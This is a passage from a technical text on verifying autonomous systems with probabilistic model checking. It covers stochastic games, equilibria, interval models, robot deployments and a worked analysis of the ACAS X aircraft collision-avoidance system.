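A second rule covers sequences whose order nobody can predict. The engineer looks for a condition on the aircraft's starting state with two properties. Whenever the condition holds at the start of a scenario, the error probability must be at most $\varepsilon$, and if no error occurs, the condition must hold again at the end. The error probability over any $k$ scenarios is then at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. In the small example, one such condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. (Watson and colleagues use 0.15 for $\varepsilon$ here, but a start with probability 0.7 in the first state gives $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.17$.)

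For TaxiNet in bright light, Watson and colleagues find a condition with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which limits the error probability over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, the best they report is $\varepsilon = 0.306$, and the limit reaches 84% after five scenarios. That bound is too high to certify anything, but the developer can learn from it that the network's performance in the dark needs fixing. In a second study, of a simulated model race car, the same rule proves that the car never fails on any number of straight segments. With right turns added, $\varepsilon$ is 0.13, and with left turns as well it is 0.74, so they suggest keeping the car to clockwise tracks until it is improved.

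The method assumes that an expert can name the conditions and collect images for each. Here the light changes only between scenarios and is always either bright or dark, so dusk has no model. (Conditions that nobody has sampled are a separate problem, which belongs with events missing from the model.)

### Environments drawn from a distribution

A drone that must be safe in the worst imaginable weather may never fly. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) contrasts this worst-case approach with one that treats the environment itself as random. The engineer then seeks a guarantee that holds for most environments, with a stated risk that it does not hold.

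Schnitzer and colleagues apply this idea to a drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The wind differs from day to day, and nobody knows its distribution or its exact effect on the drone. In light wind the short route between the obstacles is safe, but a strategy that must work on nearly every day may take a longer route. They simulate 600 environments, use half to find a strategy, and test it on the other half.

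Each test environment is unknown, so they learn an interval MDP for it from up to a million simulated flights. They allow a 1 in 10,000 chance that at least one of its ranges is wrong. The drone model has 86,912 transitions, so if all of them were unknown, each range could have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Robust value iteration then gives the strategy's lowest possible success probability in that environment. The lowest of these probabilities across all 300 environments is 0.71.

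The remaining step is to limit the chance that a new day will be worse than all 300. Suppose the 300 success probabilities were exact, and a fraction $r$ of all days fell below the lowest of them. A sample of 300 days would include none of these worse days with probability $(1-r)^{300}$, which is below 1% if $r$ is more than about 0.015. Because the success probabilities come from ranges that may be wrong, Schnitzer and colleagues obtain a weaker limit of 0.027.

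Their guarantee for the drone thus contains three probabilities. With 99% confidence in the whole procedure, the drone's success probability is below 0.71 on at most 2.7% of days. The success probability averaged over all days is then at least $0.973 \times 0.71 \approx 0.69$. When they drew 1,000 new environments, the success probability was below 0.71 in only 0.3% of them.

An operator can ask for a higher success probability by ignoring the worst test environments. Leaving out the worst ten raises the limit on the risk from 2.7% to 7.5%, and 5.7% of the new environments fell below the higher threshold. But the guarantee covers only new environments drawn from the same wind distribution.

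### Robots that update their models in service

A robot in service can keep collecting data and repeat the calculation. With a parametric model, it only has to put the new miss rate into $p^3$. It is harder to decide how far back the data should go. With Hoeffding's inequality, 738 readings give a margin of 0.05. If the miss rate may have drifted and the robot uses only its last 100 readings, the margin is 0.136. For an observed miss rate of 0.1, the worst-case collision probability then rises from 0.0034 to about 0.013, even if the camera has not changed.

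The robots of the STRANDS project updated an MDP in this way while working in an office building and an elderly care home. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes how engineers drew a map of places and the routes between them. Each time a robot travelled a route, it recorded how long the trip took and whether it succeeded. Another program looked for patterns that repeat over time and predicted each route's success probability and travel time for when the robot would next use it. The robot put these predictions into its MDP and solved it again to find a strategy for reaching its next target, so it learned to avoid places where it had got stuck before.

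*Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) describes a similar approach in the CoBot robots, which learned when people would be available to help them.

The STRANDS robots ran for 104 days and covered 116 km over four deployments. Their longest run without expert help lasted 28 days. They still often got into difficulty. In the two 2015 deployments, they made 1,700 attempts to recover from failing to find a path. Of these, 707 worked, meaning no further failure followed within a minute or a metre. When a robot was stuck on carpet, only 16 of 263 attempts worked.

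Avoiding routes that have failed can also keep a robot's information out of date. If a chair blocks a corridor for a week and the robot then stays away, it gets no evidence that the chair has gone. Hawes and colleagues dealt with this trade-off in another task, in which the robot offered information to people in the care home. The robot deliberately visited some places because it was unsure whether anyone there would use its screen. Successful interactions per day increased during the deployment, but there was no control group.

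The 2015 deployments consisted of seven continuous runs. A decorator ended one by switching the robot off, bugs in the project's own software ended two, and faults in other software or hardware ended the remaining four. The navigation MDP included a success probability for every route on the map but did not include probabilities for any of these events.

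## Modelling the other agents

The crossing robot shares the road with a pedestrian and may also meet delivery vans, cyclists and other robots. An engineer can assign fixed probabilities to the actions of each of these other agents, or leave the agent's choices open and assume the worst. The engineer can also model the agent as a player in a game, where the players either take turns or move at the same time. Results for the same robot can differ greatly between these four models.

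### Behaviour learned from data

The simplest approach is to watch people at the crossing and count how many step out. If the pedestrian steps out with probability $q$ after three missed readings, the collision probability is $0.001q$, so the robot meets the delivery company's limit of 0.0001 if $q$ is at most 0.1. If 5 out of 100 people stepped out, the 95% Wilson interval for $q$ would be 0.022 to 0.112, and the robot would not pass because the upper end is slightly above 0.1. With 10 out of 200, the interval would be 0.027 to 0.090, and the robot would pass.

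Counting becomes impractical when the agent makes a long series of decisions. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's apparent goals from their behaviour and derives a strategy from them. In the example, a person flies a drone that must keep watching three regions while avoiding restricted zones and enemy aircraft. The learned strategy depends on the distance to each of these and breaks the requirement with probability 0.496. The paper then computes a corrected strategy that deviates from the learned one by at most 0.038.

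A learned model stays accurate only if people keep behaving as they did during data collection. But if local people notice that the robot nearly always stops, more of them may step out in front of it. Once more than one in ten do so, the robot no longer meets the company's limit, even though the robot itself hasn't changed. A single value of $q$ also cannot represent any link between the person's behaviour and the robot's errors. In heavy rain, for example, people may hurry across just when the camera works worst.

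### Open choices on both sides

Computing the worst case avoids these assumptions, and an ordinary MDP is enough if only the pedestrian has open choices. But the robot may also have a choice after two misses, between driving on and taking the third reading. If the MDP leaves both agents' choices open, the maximum collision probability is 0.01, which occurs if the robot drives on and the pedestrian steps out. The minimum is 0, which occurs if the pedestrian waits. The company needs neither number, because the maximum is calculated as if the robot were trying to hit the pedestrian, and the minimum as if the pedestrian were trying to help the robot avoid a collision.

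A turn-based stochastic game fixes this by assigning each state to one player, who chooses the action there. Value iteration then uses a minimum in the robot's states and a maximum in the pedestrian's:

$$x_s = \begin{cases} \min_a \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\,x_{s'} & \text{if the robot chooses in } s,\\[2pt] \max_a \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\,x_{s'} & \text{if the pedestrian chooses in } s. \end{cases}$$

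In the worst case, the pedestrian steps out, so driving on after two misses has value 1. Taking the third reading has value 0.1, so the robot takes it. The value at the start is therefore $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$.

In PRISM-games, the query `<<robot>> Pmin=? [ F "collision" ]` returns the lowest collision probability that the robot can ensure, whatever the other players do. The double brackets are the coalition operator and can contain any group of players. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, `<<human>> P>=0.6 [ !"crash" U "target" ]` checks whether a human operator can ensure, with probability at least 0.6, that a robot reaches its target without a crash, whatever the robot itself does.

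To answer such a query, the model checker divides the players into two sides. One side makes all the choices for the players in the brackets, and the other makes all the remaining choices. In the analysis, two robots inside the brackets therefore coordinate perfectly, even if the real robots have no radio link, and two pedestrians outside the brackets work together against them, even if the real pedestrians are strangers.

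The game is zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Its value is the result that each side can guarantee against the other. If $\sigma_1$ is the robot's strategy and $\sigma_2$ the pedestrian's, then

$$\inf_{\sigma_1}\sup_{\sigma_2} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(\text{collision}) = \sup_{\sigma_2}\inf_{\sigma_1} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(\text{collision}).$$

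In these games, it makes no difference which side announces its strategy first. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, notes that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for them, unlike for MDPs, but that value iteration works well in practice. Each player also has an optimal strategy that needs neither memory nor randomness.

### Who moves first

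Turn-based games suit agents that alternate, such as an operator who picks a direction and a robot that then picks a speed. If agents act at the same time, the engineer has to invent an order, and that choice can completely change the result.

Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and another agent tries to block it. The robot gets through if the two pick different sides. Whichever agent moves second sees the other's choice and always succeeds, so the robot's value is 0 if it moves first and 1 if it moves second.

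In a concurrent stochastic game, both choose without seeing the other's move. The robot's chance of getting through is then:

| | Blocker goes left | Blocker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Robot goes right | 1 | 0 |

If the robot always goes left, the blocker can learn this and always block the left. If the robot instead goes left with probability $p$, it gets through with probability $1-p$ against a blocker on the left and $p$ against a blocker on the right, so it can guarantee only the smaller of the two. The best choice is $p = 0.5$, which gives a value of one half. The value stays at one half even if the blocker knows this strategy, but falls to 0 if the blocker can predict the output of the robot's random number generator.

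The gap widens if a blocked robot can back off and try again. With simultaneous moves, the robot gets through with probability 0.75 within two attempts, 0.875 within three, and 1 if attempts are unlimited. In the turn-based model with the blocker second, the probability stays at 0 however often the robot tries, so an engineer using that model would reject a robot that works. If the robot moved second instead, the engineer would accept a robot that fails half of its first attempts.

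The right model depends on whether one agent can see the other's move in time to react (the same question arises for the pilot of an intruding aircraft in the next section). When this is unclear, the cautious choice is to let the opponent move second.

For a concurrent game, value iteration builds a table like the one above for every state in every round, using the current values of the next states as entries. It then solves a small linear programme to find the best probabilities for the robot's actions. This takes more computation than picking the largest or smallest number. Parker also points out that some compact data structures that speed up the turn-based calculation may not work here.

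### Aims that only partly conflict

Most vans and robots are heading for their own destinations rather than trying to block others, so a zero-sum analysis, which treats them as enemies, will be too pessimistic. An alternative is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of two robots that want to swap ends on a row of three cells. If both try to enter the middle cell at once, they crash with probability 0.1, and otherwise neither moves. For simplicity, robots in neighbouring cells can swap places safely.

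Suppose each robot can move or wait. If the first robot moves into the middle while the second waits, they can then swap places, and the second robot finishes one step later. Both reach their goals with probability 1. Neither can improve on that, so this plan is an equilibrium, and so is the same plan with the robots' roles reversed.

Finding one of these equilibria with a model checker does not ensure that both robots will use the same one. If both use their strategy for going first, they keep trying to enter the middle cell until they crash. The probability of a crash within ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, and without a time limit it is 1. If both use their strategy for going second, they wait forever. In both cases, each robot's strategy belongs to an equilibrium in which nothing can go wrong.

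Some equilibria are bad even if everyone follows them. Suppose that each robot must reach its goal within two steps, and only the robot that goes first can do so. If both try to go first, both fail. Neither would gain by waiting, because it would then miss the deadline anyway, so this is also an equilibrium, with a 0.1 probability of a crash.

PRISM-games therefore looks for a social-welfare equilibrium, which has the highest total for all players among the equilibria. Here that total is 1, because one robot succeeds with certainty and the other fails with certainty. The query is

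`<<robot1:robot2>>max=? (P[ F<=2 "goal1" ] + P[ F<=2 "goal2" ])`

with a colon between players who have separate aims. A high total can hide a poor result for one player. For example, a total of 1.55 for two robots guarantees each of them only 0.55.

Parker describes two alternatives that treat the players more evenly. In a correlated equilibrium, all players see a public random signal, such as a traffic light, and act on it. If the signal decides which robot goes first, each takes 2.5 steps on average, instead of 2 for one and 3 for the other. A correlated equilibrium also takes less computation to find. The other alternative, social fairness, picks the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the players' results.

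An equilibrium guarantees that a player who deviates alone will not benefit, but the deviation may still harm others. If the second robot moves when it should wait, both robots may crash. It might do so because of a bug, or because its software has a different aim from the one in the model, such as saving battery. Pedestrians may deviate because they are drunk or looking at their phones, and two players may deviate together. The zero-sum value covers all of these cases if the model includes the actions involved, so it is the safer basis for a collision limit. Equilibria are more useful for designing a fleet in which one company writes all the software.

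They can also show what selfish users might do. Parker cites a study of an energy-management protocol in which households delay their consumption at random to avoid overloading the grid. Model checking showed that the protocol had weaknesses if some households behaved selfishly, and a simple incentive scheme helped.

### A drone and its operator

The most closely studied human in this literature is probably the operator of a surveillance drone. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 2015 study by Feng and colleagues, in which the drone photographs places along a road network. Some areas are restricted because flying there is dangerous or might reveal the drone to an enemy. Such missions normally need at least two people, one to fly and one to run the camera. Here, the drone does most of the flying, and a single operator mainly handles the camera but can also influence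 the route.

If an image is poor, the operator makes the drone loiter and take another. The model includes the effects of the operator's skill, workload and fatigue on the mission, so it represents the operator partly through probabilities. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' results from a turn-based game version, a shorter mission means a higher chance of straying into a restricted area, and this trade-off depends on how accurate the operator is.

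In the worst case, the operator keeps the drone loitering for ever. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) excludes this by assuming that the operator is fair, meaning that it cannot for ever ignore an option that comes up infinitely often. At certain waypoints the operator may choose the route, but hands the decision back to the drone with a fixed probability. When that probability is 0.5, the drone's computed strategy is to follow the best circuit of six waypoints whenever it can.

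Fairness makes the game solvable but does not limit how long the drone loiters. A fair operator might let the drone go after one extra photograph or after a thousand, so this assumption cannot help show that the drone will get home before its fuel runs out. To show that, the engineer needs a limit on the number of loops or a probability for each loop.

### Games with uncertain probabilities

All of these games need exact probabilities for the outcomes of the players' moves. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces them with ranges. Its interval concurrent game gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each next state, for every combination of the players' actions. As in an interval MDP, nature picks the actual probabilities.

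In a zero-sum game, nature joins the opponent's side. He and Parker prove that the value is the same whether nature picks before or after the players move. This saves computation, since the program can settle nature's choices first and then solve an ordinary matrix game. In each round, it does the following for every state:

1. For each combination of actions, it finds the worst distribution inside the ranges, using the same greedy method as for interval MDPs.
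2. It puts the resulting values into a table and solves that as a matrix game.

Suppose the robot can fail even on the side the blocker leaves open. It gets past with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 on an open left side, and between 0.9 and 1 on an open right side. Nature picks the lowest values, 0.7 and 0.9. If the robot goes left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $0.9(1-p)$ against a blocker on the left and $0.7p$ against a blocker on the right. Its best choice is $p = 0.5625$, which makes these equal and guarantees a success probability of about 0.394. Using the midpoints of the ranges would give 0.434. The robot goes left more often, although the left is the worse route, because the blocker guards the right more often.

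He and Parker added this method to PRISM-games and tested it on existing models, usually letting each uncertain probability vary by up to 0.01 in either direction.

| Model | Type of query | States | Time with exact probabilities | Time with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots on a 12 × 12 grid | Zero-sum | 20,450 | 16 s | 32 s |
| Seven-player communication network | Zero-sum | 104,897 | 3,526 s | 3,729 s |
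| Aloha, a protocol for sharing a radio channel | Zero-sum | 2,237,981 | 4,670 s | 4,261 s |
| Two robots on a 12 × 12 grid | Equilibrium | 20,450 | 9 s | 2,896 s |
| Aloha with a deadline | Equilibrium | 413,035 | 4 s | 3,306 s |

For zero-sum queries, the ranges at most roughly double the running time, and in the largest Aloha model they reduce it because the values converge in fewer iterations. The number of actions affects running time more than the number of states. The communication network takes almost as long to check as an Aloha model with twenty times as many states, because the Aloha players seldom have more than one action to choose from.

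Small ranges can have large effects over many steps. On the 12 × 12 grid with exact probabilities, one robot can guarantee at most a 0.52 probability of reaching its goal within 12 steps without a crash. Allowing an error of 0.01 in each probability lowers this to 0.42.

Computing equilibria is much slower because the strategies must remain an equilibrium for every set of probabilities inside the ranges. The program lists the equilibria under the probabilities that are worst for the players' total. For each one, it then solves an interval MDP per player to find how much that player could gain by deviating under the most favourable probabilities. It discards any candidate where a player could gain more than a small tolerance.

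Sometimes no robust equilibrium exists. Suppose a robot can take one corridor, which is clear with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, or another, which is clear with probability 0.5. Whichever corridor it picks, the other could be more likely to be clear by up to 0.1, so its largest possible regret is 0.1. Tossing a coin reduces this to 0.05, but no strategy reduces it to 0. In the grid benchmark, He and Parker found no robust equilibrium when the two robots tried to minimise their total expected travel time.

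A game can lack an exact equilibrium even without ranges. In the game Hide-or-Run, one player wants to run home and the other has a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs while the thrower throws or waits. The runner loses only by running in the round when the thrower throws. Running with probability 0.001 per round gets the runner home with probability at least 0.999. A smaller probability is better still, but a runner who never runs never gets home, so the runner has no best strategy.

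*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) describes how to learn the probabilities from simulated runs, and Hide-or-Run is one of its six small test games. The algorithm stops when its ranges are narrow enough, then returns either an approximate equilibrium or a report that no exact one exists. Such a report is correct with high probability, but the algorithm may miss some cases where none exists. For Hide-or-Run, it returned a strategy of hiding with probability 0.999. In a game with cyclic preferences, it correctly reported in all ten trials that no exact equilibrium exists.

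It needed 5.9 million runs for a game with four states and a horizon of three steps, 6.9 million for a traffic-merging game, and 43 million for a game with rare, delayed rewards. Picking actions at random in that last game took 730 million runs. In the paper's formula, the upper limit on the number of runs grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the limit by about 16.

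The algorithm also assumes that a single learner controls both players while it explores. That is possible in a simulator or with a company's own robots. At the crossing, the company cannot direct pedestrians through the many trials that learning requires, so it would first need a simulator that it trusts.

### Agents that see through neural networks

The players so far have known the exact state of the game, but a real car has only its sensors. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines a neuro-symbolic game, in which each agent observes the others and the environment through a neural network and then acts on the label the network produces. Positions can be real-valued instead of limited to cells on a grid. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) studies the version in which two agents have opposite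 aims.

Hidden information makes games harder still. If neither player sees everything, each must form beliefs about the state, about the other's beliefs, about the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) avoids this regress by letting one player see everything, including the output of the other player's neural network.

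The main example is a car approaching a crossing. A network trained on real street videos classifies a pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross, based on two successive positions of the pedestrian. The car knows only this label and its own speed, which ranges from 0 to 30 km/h, and it can speed up, hold its speed or brake. The pedestrian knows everything and may cross or turn back at any moment. This is a cautious assumption, and a later section considers when such assumptions are too cautious.

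The model contains the network itself instead of a confusion matrix. This type of network divides the possible positions into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with a single label. The program computes these regions and uses them in place of a grid, so it works with the network's true decision boundaries.

Yan and colleagues found a strategy that avoids a crash from some starting points, where the network detects the pedestrian's intention early. From another, it detects the intention much later, and they could not find a strategy that is always safe. The network tends to classify a pedestrian who is standing still as unlikely to cross, which is dangerous if that pedestrian then steps out.

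The computation is slow. For one starting point, the program ran for its full two hours and narrowed the car's score only to between 620.5 and 666.7. The upper bound had not moved since the start, probably because a perfect strategy would avoid the crash. These scores are discounted rewards, not collision probabilities. Each step of delay multiplies the penalty for a crash by 0.7, so a crash ten steps away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one.

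In a second example, a pursuer uses a network to estimate which cell of a 3 × 3 grid it is in, while the evader knows both positions exactly. With a poorly trained network, the pursuer repeatedly mistakes its own cell and avoids moves that it wrongly predicts would take it off the grid. The evader exploits this by staying in cells that the pursuer will never visit. A fixed confusion matrix would include these mistakes, but a game model is needed to find how an opponent could steer the pursuer into making them.

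### Agents that learn

Kwiatkowska and colleagues list agents that learn and adapt as an open problem for all the models in their survey. Once an agent has finished learning, however, an engineer can fix its strategy, put it into the model and check the result, as long as the agent does not change afterwards.

A zero-sum value still covers an agent that keeps learning, because a strategy in a game may depend on everything that has happened so far, and learning from experience is one such strategy. The value is pessimistic, as usual, because the robot has to prepare for the most harmful way of learning, although most pedestrians are only trying to find out whether it is safe to cross. An equilibrium describes a learner poorly, at least early on, because the learner may still be trying actions that turn out to be bad for it.

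For a prediction between these extremes, the engineer could include the learner's memory in the state. Suppose a pedestrian decides whether to step out by counting how often the robot has stopped and how often it has not, up to 100 each. This gives $101^2 = 10{,}201$ possible memories, and the crossing model grows from seven states to about 71,000, which is still easy to check. Three such pedestrians with separate counts would have about a trillion combinations of memories. A neural network that continues training has perhaps millions of parameters, too many for any existing model checker to include in the state.

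## A worked case: aircraft collision avoidance with a second aircraft and a human pilot

When two aircraft are less than a minute from colliding, an onboard system tells the pilot to climb or descend. Large passenger aircraft must carry such a system, usually the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that a small change to one of these rules can alter the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. The intended successor to TCAS, ACAS X, instead uses a table of numbers that a computer produces by solving an MDP.

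*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014), a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, used probabilistic model checking on an early version of this table because access to the current one was restricted.

### The model

The model starts 40 seconds before two aircraft reach the same horizontal position. If their heights then differ by 100 feet or less, the model counts a near-collision. One aircraft carries ACAS X, and the other is the intruder. Five variables describe the situation:

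- the height of the equipped aircraft relative to the intruder, up to 1,000 feet either way;
- the climb rate of the equipped aircraft, up to 2,500 feet per minute up or down;
- the climb rate of the intruder, with the same limits;
- the advisory that ACAS X gave one second ago;
- the pilot's state, which is either following the advisory or flying freely.

In each one-second step, ACAS X gives one of seven advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the pilot may fly freely. Two others mean the pilot should climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and the four strengthened ones mean the pilot should climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute with greater acceleration.

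In each second, the pilot starts following a first advisory with probability 1/6 and a strengthened one with probability 1/5. The average delay for a first advisory is therefore five seconds, the same as the fixed delay in TCAS's calculations, but $(5/6)^{10} \approx 16\%$ of pilots have still not responded after ten seconds. The equations also imply, oddly, that if ACAS X strengthens an advisory the pilot is already following, the pilot usually abandons it and flies at random until starting to follow the new one.

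Every second, the intruder's climb rate changes by a random amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 180 feet per minute, independent of earlier changes. Over 40 seconds, these changes give the intruder's height a standard deviation of about 440 feet. The equipped aircraft's climb rate changes in the same way while its pilot flies freely.

To build the table, the designers assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and smaller penalties to alerting the pilot, strengthening an advisory and reversing its direction. The computer worked backwards from the moment the aircraft meet to calculate the expected total penalty of every advisory in every state. ACAS X gives the advisory with the lowest expected total penalty. With the table fixed, the model is a Markov chain.

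### From continuous motion to a grid

Heights and climb rates vary continuously, but the model needs a finite number of states. The original table uses 21 values for each of the three continuous variables, 100 feet apart for height and 250 feet per minute apart for climb rates. With 13 possible combinations of advisory and pilot state, and 40 time steps, this gives

$$40 \times 21^3 \times 13 = 4{,}815{,}720$$

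states. The random drift also has to become finite. When both aircraft are flying freely, the model replaces the normal distributions with five outcomes. With probability 1/3 neither climb rate changes, and otherwise one of the two rises or falls by about 312 feet per minute. These outcomes have the same standard deviation as the original distributions.

The next state usually falls between grid points, so the model moves to one of the surrounding points at random, with closer points more likely. For example, a height difference of 130 feet becomes 100 feet with probability 0.7 and 200 feet with probability 0.3. The average is still 130, but in the final second this rounding turns a safe pass into a near-collision 70% of the time. If the grid points are 20 feet apart, 130 becomes 120 or 140, and both are safe.

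Von Essen and Giannakopoulou kept the original table and evaluated it on finer grids, averaging over starting states in which the aircraft are roughly on a collision course. They also simulated the continuous equations directly.

| Evaluation | Height spacing | Climb-rate spacing | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium grid | 50 ft | 125 ft/min | 4.85 |
| Fine grid | 10 ft | 50 ft/min | 2.90 |
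| Simulation, 38.8 million runs | None | None | 2.48 to 2.58 |

The medium grid overstates the risk by nearly a factor of two, and even the fine one overstates it by about 15%. The trend suggests that a coarse grid overstates the risk, but as they point out, it does not guarantee this. Height spacing matters most. Refining it also adds fewer states, since halving the height spacing roughly doubles the number of states, while halving the spacing of both climb rates quadruples it.

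The grid affects the design as well as the evaluation. When they built new tables on finer grids with the original costs, the tables gave fewer alerts and allowed more near-collisions. The extra detail let the computer reach a lower total cost by giving fewer alerts. By adjusting the costs, they found a table that was at least as good as the original on every measure on the medium grid. On the fine grid, it still had 20% fewer near-collisions than the original but gave slightly more alerts. They therefore recommend using simulation for the final comparison between designs.

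PRISM could load a simplified version of the model but not analyse it, so they wrote their own program.

### What the analysis found

The highest probability of a near-collision from any starting state was 6.92 in 10,000. The most likely causes were late responses by the pilot. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated the same probability given that the pilot always responds at once, the highest value was 2.30 in 100 million.

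They then looked at the most likely ways a near-collision could happen even when the pilot responds promptly. In one, the equipped aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 feet per minute, while the intruder descends slowly. On these courses the equipped aircraft would pass well above the intruder, so ACAS X gives no alert. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb, and the gap no longer changes as expected. Seven seconds later, the equipped aircraft is only 50 feet above the intruder, and ACAS X tells its pilot to descend, then to descend faster. But at that moment the intruder's climb rate starts to fall. The two end up 100 feet apart, which just counts as a near-collision. They found it encouraging that the most likely failure requires an awkward sequence of movements.

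A second query concerned situations in which ACAS X gives no advisory even though a near-collision is likely. This happens when both aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same height with less than about 12 seconds to go. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute it to the penalties used to optimize the system. In the 2025 review, Katz and colleagues explain that in a similar region of a simplified example, neither climbing nor descending would avoid the collision, so an alert would only add a penalty. A pilot might still prefer a warning to "clear of conflict". The probability of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

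The third problem was an alert that switched on, off and on again. Slow pilots caused many of these cases, but some occurred with pilots who responded promptly. In one example, ACAS X issued a climb alert for two seconds, switched it off, and issued a descend alert a second later. Changing directly from climb to descend would have incurred a reversal penalty. Switching the alert off in between brought a small reward and made the descend alert count as new, which carried a smaller penalty. This difference in penalties may be why the table switched the alert off.

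### How much depends on the pilot

The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 30,000, although the aircraft, the intruder and the table are the same. Part of this gap comes from the condition in the query, which keeps only the runs in which the pilot happened to respond at once every time. A run without any advisories always meets this condition, but a run with a first advisory and a strengthened one meets it with probability $1/6 \times 1/5 = 1/30$. The kept runs therefore include a larger share of encounters with few or no advisories. If near-collisions usually involve two advisories, as in the example above, a model whose pilot always responds at once could have a risk up to 30 times higher than the conditional probability, or about 7 in 10 million, which is still about 1,000 times lower than the figure for ordinary pilots.

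Nearly all of the calculated risk depends on the assumed response probabilities of 1/6 and 1/5. The model also draws the response independently each second, so every pilot eventually responds and hardly any ignore an advisory for half a minute. This resembles the assumption that a camera's misses are independent, and can hide a similar problem.

Suppose 1 pilot in 100 never responds. If neither aircraft reacts to the other, their height difference after 40 seconds has a standard deviation of about 620 feet, and they come within 100 feet of each other in about 13% of encounters. These pilots would add $0.01 \times 0.13 = 0.0013$ to the average risk, about five times the total simulated risk of 0.00025.

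Real pilots ignore far more advisories than that. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of recorded advisories in which pilots responded with an overall probability of only 0.56. This probability depended most on whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction and whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach to landing. Using 0.56 in the model would probably exaggerate the danger, since a pilot who can see the other aircraft on the next runway may have good reason to ignore the advisory. An engineer needs to know how often pilots fail to respond when the threat is real.

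### An intruder that only drifts

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise the 2014 analysis for its "implausible assumption" that the intruder follows a random walk. The model's intruder makes a new random change every second, whereas a pilot who decides to climb keeps climbing. In an ordinary climb, an aircraft can go from level flight to 1,500 feet per minute in six seconds with a gentle acceleration of about an eighth of gravity. In the model, the chance of gaining that much climb rate in a given six seconds is only about 1 in 3,000.

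The designers of ACAS X used the same kind of drifting intruder to build the table, so the 2014 analysis tests the table against the assumptions it was optimised for. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, make this objection and add that the analysis must be redone for every new version of ACAS X. Stroeve and colleagues argue more generally that validation needs probabilistic models independent of those used in the design. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's program would have let them change the model for the evaluation, and they planned to add a moderately hostile intruder later.

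A rough comparison suggests their encounters were easy. In their model, ACAS X reduces the risk from about 13% to 0.025%, a factor of about 500. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues reports simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft has it. ACAS X is a better system than TCAS, but much of the difference between these factors probably comes from the models.

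### Proofs that cover every movement

Another approach avoids probabilities for the intruder altogether. A hybrid system combines discrete decisions, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion described by differential equations, so it needs no grid. Jeannin and colleagues use a theorem prover to find safe regions. From any position and velocity in an advisory's safe region, a near-collision is impossible if the pilot follows the advisory. (Here a near-collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.)

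For an advisory to climb, the proof considers the least the pilot may do. Let $v$ be the current climb rate, $v_{\text{lo}}$ the advised one and $a$ the minimum acceleration. If the pilot responds immediately, the height gained after $t$ seconds is at least

$$\begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{until the aircraft reaches } v_{\text{lo}},\\[2pt] v_{\text{lo}}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{\text{lo}}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

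If the intruder stays more than 100 feet below this path, or more than 500 feet to the side of it, it is also safe from every faster climb. For an aircraft in level flight, an advised rate of 1,500 feet per minute and an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the second line is about $25t - 39$ feet. A pilot who starts at the intruder's height needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, and a five-second delay nearly doubles that time.

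They compared the regions with the advisories in a later ACAS X table, which has 648 billion states. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They tested 196 billion states against the requirement that an advisory be safe without later correction. About 15 billion failed even though a safe advisory existed. Many of these failures were harmless because ACAS X would correct the advisory in time. When they allowed one correction, between 32 million and 899 million states in the full table still failed, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

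In one failure, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder 20 seconds away. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither changes course, they pass 560 feet apart. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off, the intruder descends 500 feet and passes about 30 feet above, unless another advisory comes in time. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it.

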